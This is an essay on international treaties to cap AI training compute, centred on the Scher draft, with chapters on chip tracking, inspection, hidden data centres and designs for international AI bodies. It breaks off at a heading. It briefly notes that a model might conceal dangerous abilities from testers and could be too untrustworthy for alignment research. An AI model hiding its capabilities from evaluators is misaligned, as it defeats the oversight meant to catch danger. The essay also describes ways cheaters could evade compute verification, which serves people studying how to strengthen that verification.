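*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning all AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. The most detailed version of such a cap is the Scher draft, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. A council of those two countries would run the treaty at first, and enforcement would range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

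The draft has 15 articles, but these are the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring, use only approved methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, with more than 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
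| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in declared, monitored sites |

Scher and his co-authors call the numbers their best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because models of that size seemed safe with the algorithms of mid-2025 and the cap left some room for error. The limit would be severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and GPT-4 took roughly 21 times the cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using all of these models, because the draft targets new training, and data centres could keep running them under supervision. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

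In the middle band, a developer would hand over its training code, data and estimated FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers would not have to report training below 10²² FLOP, so the treaty relies on the chip limit to stop a small unmonitored cluster from going far above that threshold.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. Scher's group gets 7.3 days and two years because it assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Under either estimate, a hobbyist could train a small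 model on sixteen chips without permission, but using them to train a model of the banned size would take years.

A cheater could get there sooner by linking several small clusters. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on a task, but small clusters are the hardest to find. The treaty text gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, while the timetable in the draft's appendix allows until the second year to find those with between 16 and 100 chips. For most of that time, a state could honestly report that it had declared every cluster it knew about and still have missed some.

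Running a finished model does not count towards a compute cap either. In August 2025, Scher and his colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That view looks out of date. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI used in research caused most of the acceleration. Supervisors would therefore also need to know whether a data centre running only finished models was using them to design new ones. Scher and his colleagues foresaw this and warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

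### Why the draft also bans research

The same amount of computation produces a better model each year because researchers keep improving the algorithms. Scher's group uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued under the treaty, the upper cap would have to fall at the same rate to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable. The last column of this table shows how long 16 H100s, at 40% utilisation, would take to reach each cap.

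| Years after the treaty starts | Cap that holds capability constant | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |

After a little over four years, the upper cap would fall to the 10²² threshold below which nobody has to report anything. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could then take 18 days to train a model as capable as the largest one the treaty allowed at the start. A few years later, ordinary home computers might be enough, and Scher and his co-authors think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. If their cap was right for the algorithms of mid-2025, then at the same rate it would have to fall to about 2 × 10²³ by December 2026.

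Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body could plan for a steady decline in the computation needed, but a jump like that might come without warning.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
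- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

The treaty's technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which states must monitor, and a prohibited one. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

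A government can't measure research in FLOP, so it would have to track the people who do it. Scher's group estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. A large state could monitor several thousand people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. The draft provides for interviews and whistleblower protection, but a small group that believed in its work could probably stay hidden for some time.

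### Objections to banning research

Scher and his co-authors accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their precedents show why. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the constitutional right to free speech. A ban on publishing machine learning papers would raise the same question about a much larger field.

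The ban's boundary would also be hard to draw. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of molecules may have found a cheaper way to train any model. An official would tell the chemist so, perhaps after years of work, and the chemist could not discuss the finding with the colleagues best placed to check it. Some scientists would avoid the whole area to be safe. Researchers do sometimes accept limits when they see the danger themselves, as biologists did at Asilomar in 1975 when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But that agreement was voluntary and much narrower than this ban, which would cover most of what AI companies do.

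Some critics think a ban would also make the world less safe. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that it would stifle open research in democracies and leave development to outlaws, and that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. The first point applies to a ban in one country or only in democracies, which is why the draft is meant to have global membership. The second depends on somebody being able to build the good one first. Scher's group replies that attack may take fewer resources than defence in areas such as biological weapons, and that defenders may need time to catch up even where they would eventually win.

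The objection about lost benefits is harder to dismiss. The US technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) opposed the Sanders bill because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The Scher draft protects narrow tools, but it would stop developers from improving general systems that can read a whole scientific literature and plan experiments. Many of the hoped-for discoveries depend on those systems.

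### Costs, stages and the end of the halt

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would take losses, and there would be some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the plan is still worth it because many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. Someone who puts the risk at a hundredth of that, or who thinks a halt would barely reduce it, could accept the rest of the argument and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also write that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely matching text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says its writers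 are not well versed in international law.

The halt has no fixed end date. Conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher's group concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but wants a treaty that can last longer in case alignment proves hard. Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. The group thinks this might work, but also thinks early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it.

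These conditions depend on judgement, so the halt could easily outlast its purpose. Officials can always ask for more evidence, and they will get more blame for lifting a ban too early than for keeping it too long. A review conference every three years would at least force governments to discuss whether the halt should continue, but only the governing council could change the terms.

The draft's staged version begins with much smaller commitments. In the first stage, the two powers make a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on dangerous systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test them, and in the fourth, the full treaty takes effect. The fifth stage is preparing for superintelligence, and the sixth is building it. Scher and his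 co-authors present this as one hypothetical path. A government can take the early steps without accepting the case for a ban, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, each year these steps take makes the later limits harder to enforce.

### Pauses triggered by test results

A conditional pause would let development continue until tests find something dangerous. This suits people who doubt the risk, because it would restrict little if the tests found nothing. The Scher draft includes a conditional pause for approved training runs, which its technical body could stop if monitoring showed worrying abilities or behaviour. But the draft rejects waiting for such a signal before setting any limits, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

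Companies have made promises of this kind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying they would stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. In 2023, Anthropic similarly committed to pause scaling or delay deployment. At the time of the release, Sanders argued that none of the three had done anything meaningful to keep its word. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks two months later.

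Events at OpenAI in August 2026 show how a trigger can fail. The company announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. Soon afterwards, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models reached such ratings. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes both events. It was written for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, but the facts come from OpenAI and the newspaper.

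A test result of "cannot rule out" is hard to use as a trigger for a pause. Pausing whenever there is uncertainty might stop development often, sometimes when there is no danger, but pausing only for proven danger gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. A treaty would have to settle which side bears the burden of proof, and it would need testers whom the developer can't dismiss. Even good testers may miss an ability that a model conceals, a danger the UN panel has warned about.

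The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios described in July, relies on slowing AI development. It would work even if no test ever detected danger, but governments would still need a way to measure the pace of development.

### What international law already requires

States have some duties even without an AI treaty. In the Trail Smelter case, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in the United States. International law now includes a wider duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises Jon Truby's argument that this duty, together with the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection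 of life, supports coordinated action before a crisis. Truby wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures.

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Such warnings may also matter in a dispute, because reasonable care depends on what a state knew or should have known. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly called for a slower pace on safety grounds, so the US government would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseen.

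The duty is still a weak substitute for a treaty. It requires only reasonable effort, so a state that regulated its developers sensibly would not be in breach even if one of them caused a disaster. It sets no FLOP limit and lists no forbidden abilities, and states would disagree about what is reasonable. If an American model destroyed a Nairobi hospital's records, Kenya could claim that the United States had been careless. But the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority in the 1980s, so the court probably could not hear the case without American consent.

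## How compliance could be checked

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP means little if neither side can tell whether the other has kept to it. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another keeps the rules. Most proposals for AI do this by tracking chips because chips, unlike code and data, cannot be copied.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking whether a country's declared computers do what it says they do and checking whether it has others that it hasn't declared. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent monitoring of declared computers achieves little if undeclared ones are easy to hide.

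### Counting chips at the factory

New chips are relatively easy to track because a few companies dominate key stages of production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC and ASML dominate their stages, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a declared data centre. Manufacturers and inspectors would see these records, which would show only whether new chips reached their declared destinations, not what they later computed. Tracking needs no new technology, but governments would have to set up a worldwide chip registry. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, and Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for leading chips are infeasible for now.

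A factory record doesn't prove where a chip is a year later, but the chip can help show its location by replying to a message from a trusted server. It signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Engineers have tried a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for a chip company. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method can't locate a chip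 in transit, because the chip has to be running and connected, and a capable state might be able to falsify the result.

Inspectors could also choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so this may not be very disruptive. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

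### Finding the chips already sold

The Scher draft also requires locating existing chips, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon far exceeds that number. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would then visit to count them and compare the declarations with sales and customs records.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using only public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Training Grok 4 in three months would take about 60,000 H100s at the speed the Scher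 draft assumes, or about 160,000 at a more cautious 40% of their full 16-bit speed. Even on the cautious figure, a million would be enough for six such runs at once. Inspectors can't assume that the unaccounted-for chips are doing ordinary work, although most of them probably are.

Counting also has to withstand fraud. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included a staged inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the machines work, and consider paper records alone weak evidence.

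### Checking what declared chips are doing

A chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find out:

| Method | What it records | Who would see it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Equipment, cabling, any movement of chips | Inspectors, with the owner's staff beside them | Usable |
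| Power meters and similar sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Analysis computers that both sides have vetted | Sensors are simple, but the analysis needs work |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The same vetted computers | Needs development |
| Re-running parts of a declared job | Code, data and intermediate results | A sealed computer cluster that both sides guard | Needs development |
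| Features built into chips | A signed log of what each chip ran | Software that reports only whether the job complied | Limited versions exist, probably too easy to hack |

Most of these methods help inspectors account for the work that chips do. The owner of the chips declares every large job, and inspectors re-run random pieces to check the declarations. They then estimate how much work the chips did in total and compare it with the declared amount.

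A technique for estimating a site's computation can be accurate enough to enforce a high limit on training but too inaccurate to enforce a low one. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, which perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, up to 5 × 10²³ operations a month could go unexplained. That would add up to the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two months. Two other proposals ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 160 years to reach at the same rate.

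Inspectors could reduce the problem by limiting what the hardware can do. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips answering questions in text send out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. Such a group could serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code, and existing technology would probably need only minor modifications.

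Features built into chips would give the clearest view, because every other method involves inferring from outside what the chips are doing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic. But a rival government would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

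Some researchers prefer to check compliance with separate devices added to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on processors that only one side trusts. The recording would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but inspectors would still have to judge whether that use was legal.

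Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about verification in an emergency, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. When inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, they can require the owner to switch it off. A shutdown is easy to verify, but very expensive for a company that has done nothing wrong.

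### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail if the limits get stricter. The table gives the figures behind this expectation, and its last column assumes H100s running at 40% of full speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling equipment, seen from above | Data centres with at least that much power (2023 estimate) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
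|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Distinctive | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Common on commercial buildings | 1,325 to 30,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9.5 months |

Satellites can already look for the first kind of site without anyone's permission. The 10 MW limit comes from a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips, but they can't fully rule it out. Electricity records can point to buildings with a high, constant load, but the local utility has to share the records, and many ordinary businesses have the same pattern.

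National intelligence agencies could also check compliance using intercepted messages, financial records and human sources. These methods are available now and don't need the other side's cooperation. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from intelligence agencies. But an agency may not want to reveal how it knows something, so other governments have to accept its claim without seeing the evidence or do without the information. Small states would depend on what the large ones chose to share.

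Secret projects also need people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 94% with 287 people, but only 18% with 20. As AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and leaks will become a weaker check on compliance.

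### Catching a violation in time

Suppose a monthly check has a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, independently of earlier checks. The chance that the site stays hidden is 0.8⁶, or 26%, over six months and 0.8¹², or 7%, over twelve. Adding a second independent method with the same monthly chance of detection would cut the six-month figure to 7%.

It matters a great deal whether the checks are independent. If half of all hidden sites were instead invisible to the method, and it found each of the others with probability 0.4 a month, the average chance of detection in the first month would still be 0.2, but the invisible half would remain hidden even after ten years. Repeating a check that fails for the same reason every time achieves almost nothing, so combining satellites with sales records and informants is worthwhile even if each is mediocre.

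A year may also be too long to wait. The site with 1,000 H100s in the table reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so it might face only one check, which it would escape four times out of five. The site with 100 H100s would face nine checks and have a 13% chance of escaping them all. Inspectors who arrive during training can stop it, but once training is finished, the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere, and closing the site would no longer undo the violation. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could soon turn the material into a bomb.

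More sensitive checks would find hidden sites sooner but raise more false alarms. If a monthly screening of 10,000 ordinary data centres wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 false leads a month. If there were also one real hidden site, with a 20% chance of being flagged each month, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. Each false lead takes inspectors' time and may expose an innocent company's secrets. An accusation between governments can do much more damage, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

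Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause at the site, and only then consider partial penalties. This protects the innocent, but each step gives a real violator more time, and a 29-day training run leaves inspectors little time to act.

### Checking a ban on research

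The Scher draft also bans some research, which leaves much less physical trace than a large training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. A limit of 8 H100s would still have allowed about half of them. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours.

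The draft lets anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them. Even perfect chip monitoring would therefore miss research on this scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world.

A research ban might still work despite this finding. Barnett counted only published experiments, and the failed attempts before them may have taken far more computation, although people with few chips would also use them more carefully. The hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median will be about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would probably have to test its best ideas on a bigger cluster at some point, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing.

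Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how people use declared chips, and three for preventing the spread of dangerous models, data and methods. A few, such as having national leaders publicly declare that secret research is a serious offence, are not verification in the usual sense.

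A treaty could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty could also offer asylum to informants' families. Inspectors could interview researchers about their recent work, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. Both methods could start quickly, but interviews work only if inspectors can tell when researchers are lying. Polygraphs are another option, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

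In the second group, resident auditors would work full-time inside a company, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could observe daily work and provide good evidence about that company, but none about a team working elsewhere. AI tools could screen far more code than auditors could read and report only suspected violations, but both sides would first have to agree that the tools were capable enough and that nobody had tampered with them.

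The third group includes inspections of training on large monitored clusters, in which inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods. This may be the most useful check on secret research. A team could still make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but it would struggle to use the discovery at scale without revealing it.

A ban could also work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would reduce work on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. That guess depends on humans doing the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs little besides chips, so the search for hidden data centres becomes even more important.

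### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have learned

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines bookkeeping for nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. In the late 1980s its inspections concentrated on individual facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the agency has since looked at everything it can learn about a state's nuclear capabilities. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

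Inspectors for an AI treaty couldn't use all of the IAEA's methods. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes years later, but training an AI model leaves no such residue. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer comparison for a ban on AI research, since small laboratories can do the work it forbids. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

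The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself, may reveal something about its intelligence sources, and invites a demand in return. The right may still deter some cheating, but the record suggests that an AI treaty shouldn't rely on governments to accuse one another. Inspectors could instead choose some sites at random every month, so that a visit wouldn't imply suspicion.

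### Whose secrets inspectors would see

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says verification should ideally show that a state is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. An inspector who sees more gets stronger evidence, but more secrets could leak.

Commercial secrets are probably the easiest to protect. A company's most valuable secret is often a model's weights. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where agreed tests could run on secret models. The company would control what information leaves the building, and the inspectors would make sure the tests ran properly. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". Such a centre wouldn't need speculative technology, but someone would have to build it and persuade rival governments to trust it.

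Compliance is harder to check where military secrets are involved. The same kind of chip can train a chatbot or analyse a rival's submarines, and defence ministries don't want foreigners inspecting their military work. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of work. Exempting military data centres from a treaty would leave a gap large enough to defeat it. A compromise might let inspectors count the chips and limit the connections between them without reading the code. Governments have accepted uncomfortable disclosures before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

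Personal privacy gets less attention in these negotiations because the people affected don't take part in them. One of the 28 mechanisms would scan what users type into AI systems for signs of banned research. Many AI companies already scan for other misuse, but a treaty would add international inspectors who need proof that the scanning covers everything. Other mechanisms would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices, or allow searches of their homes and files. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and suggests safeguards such as requiring an international judge to approve each search. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk.

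The loss of privacy depends heavily on the limits a treaty sets. With a ban only above 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would deal mainly with a few very large companies. The Scher draft would involve everyone who owns more than 16 H100s, and its research ban could put tens of thousands of people under some form of monitoring.

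## Who would run an international AI body

Inspections require an organisation to employ the inspectors and decide how to respond to violations. Most current designs for such a body go back to two surveys. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight jobs it might do, from supporting safety research to controlling chips, and grouped them into four possible organisations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) compared existing agencies and worked out one design in detail. An earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), proposed an international AI organisation that would start as a forum for debate, because states would not yet give it binding powers.

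Four designs come up most often. Three copy an existing institution, and the fourth, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), exists only on paper.

| Design | Members and votes | Money and staff | Main power | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | 180 states; a board of 35 with one vote each | About €436 million a year; about 2,500 staff | Inspects sites and reports violations | States don't trust each other's declarations |
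| Standards body, like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 193 states; a council of 36 with one vote each | Roughly C$100 million a year; several hundred staff | Sets standards and audits governments | National rules differ or go unenforced |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN, the European particle physics centre | About 25 states with one vote each | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year; more than 2,500 staff | Runs shared equipment | Research costs too much for one country |
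| Single project (MAGIC) | Open to all states; no voting rule given | No figures given | Sole right to develop advanced AI | Developers race each other |

### Inspectors and standard-setters

No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, which decides most matters by simple majority. The board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, with seats reassigned as countries advance or fall behind. But Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces seven decades of argument over who gets a seat on the IAEA's board. VCDNP (2026), the Vienna research centre that published the study, counts 12 member states that can't sit on the board because they belong to no regional group.

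The agency cannot force a state to comply. It can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. In February 2026 it stopped all its in-field verification work in Iran, according to its head's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). The agency also lacks secure funding. By June it could pay for its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). An AI inspectorate with the same finances might have to stop visiting data centres partway through a year.

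A standards body would leave inspections to national regulators. Trager and colleagues propose one that would certify countries, not companies. Each government would license large training runs (they suggest above 10²⁴ FLOP), the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The international body would then audit whether each government had the right laws and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Aviation already works much like this. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country falls below ICAO standards.

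This design keeps foreign inspectors out of companies, which makes it easier for the leading states to accept. Small states could ask the body to do the monitoring for them. But the design covers only civilian AI, and the threat of an import ban puts more pressure on small countries than on large ones. Most countries seem unlikely to give up American AI because a US regulator failed an audit. Ho and colleagues also warn that international standard-setting is slow, while frontier models become outdated within a year.

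### Laboratories and the single project

CERN's members pay according to their national income and share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Ho and colleagues apply this arrangement to an "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers the computing power and model access needed for safety work. The project would not stop others from building AI systems. It might do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the companies where safety work is most needed, and those companies might refuse to share models that outsiders could copy.

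Secrecy is a larger difference. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results, but an AI laboratory that did so could be giving others instructions for building stronger models. The physicist John Ellis, in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), says CERN's refusal of military work helped it become a global centre, used by some 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries. But an international charter does not guarantee international control. The nuclear research institute at Dubna has members from many countries, but Russia provides most of the money and staff and dominates its policies, according to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026).

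Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose one secure facility, in a neutral place such as Singapore, with the sole right to train models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would expand slowly if they succeeded, and stop and wait if they failed. All members would share the benefits, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries, but only vetted researchers would see the work, and they would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison.

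With only one project there is no race, at least while the ban on everyone else holds. *Taking control* (2023) contains the same group of ideas and promises "democratic oversight" of the project. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would vote on whether a model was safe enough, and they set political feasibility aside. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so the project might in practice be a halt. Hausenloy and colleagues also give weak evidence that the project could keep its secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb.

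More recent designs fill some of the gaps. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN and the Manhattan Project are poor models because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. It proposes Intelsat as a model instead, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a constitution based on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other eight founders would share 15%, and the rest would go to later members and countries in good standing. Companies would build the AGI under contract.

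The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. The requirement for founders' agreement matters because the United States might reach two-thirds of the votes without any ally. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23% and those shares didn't count, the United States would hold 52/77, or 67.5%, of the remaining votes.

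The project would need far more money than the IAEA. Forethought expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members paid for one such run in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay $520 billion and the eight allies $150 billion. The project would also train models three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, to get far enough ahead to be able to pause. Forethought acknowledges that this could bring AGI sooner, and lists as a drawback that, if China stayed out, it could start the race the project is meant to prevent.

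Other proposals combine several institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson in which the UN would convene an AI agency, and talks between the United States and China would produce a first version by 2028. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many researchers argue against copying any single institution. That seems right, because inspecting data centres and running them involve different staff and different secrets, and a body that did both would be inspecting itself.

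### A council of two

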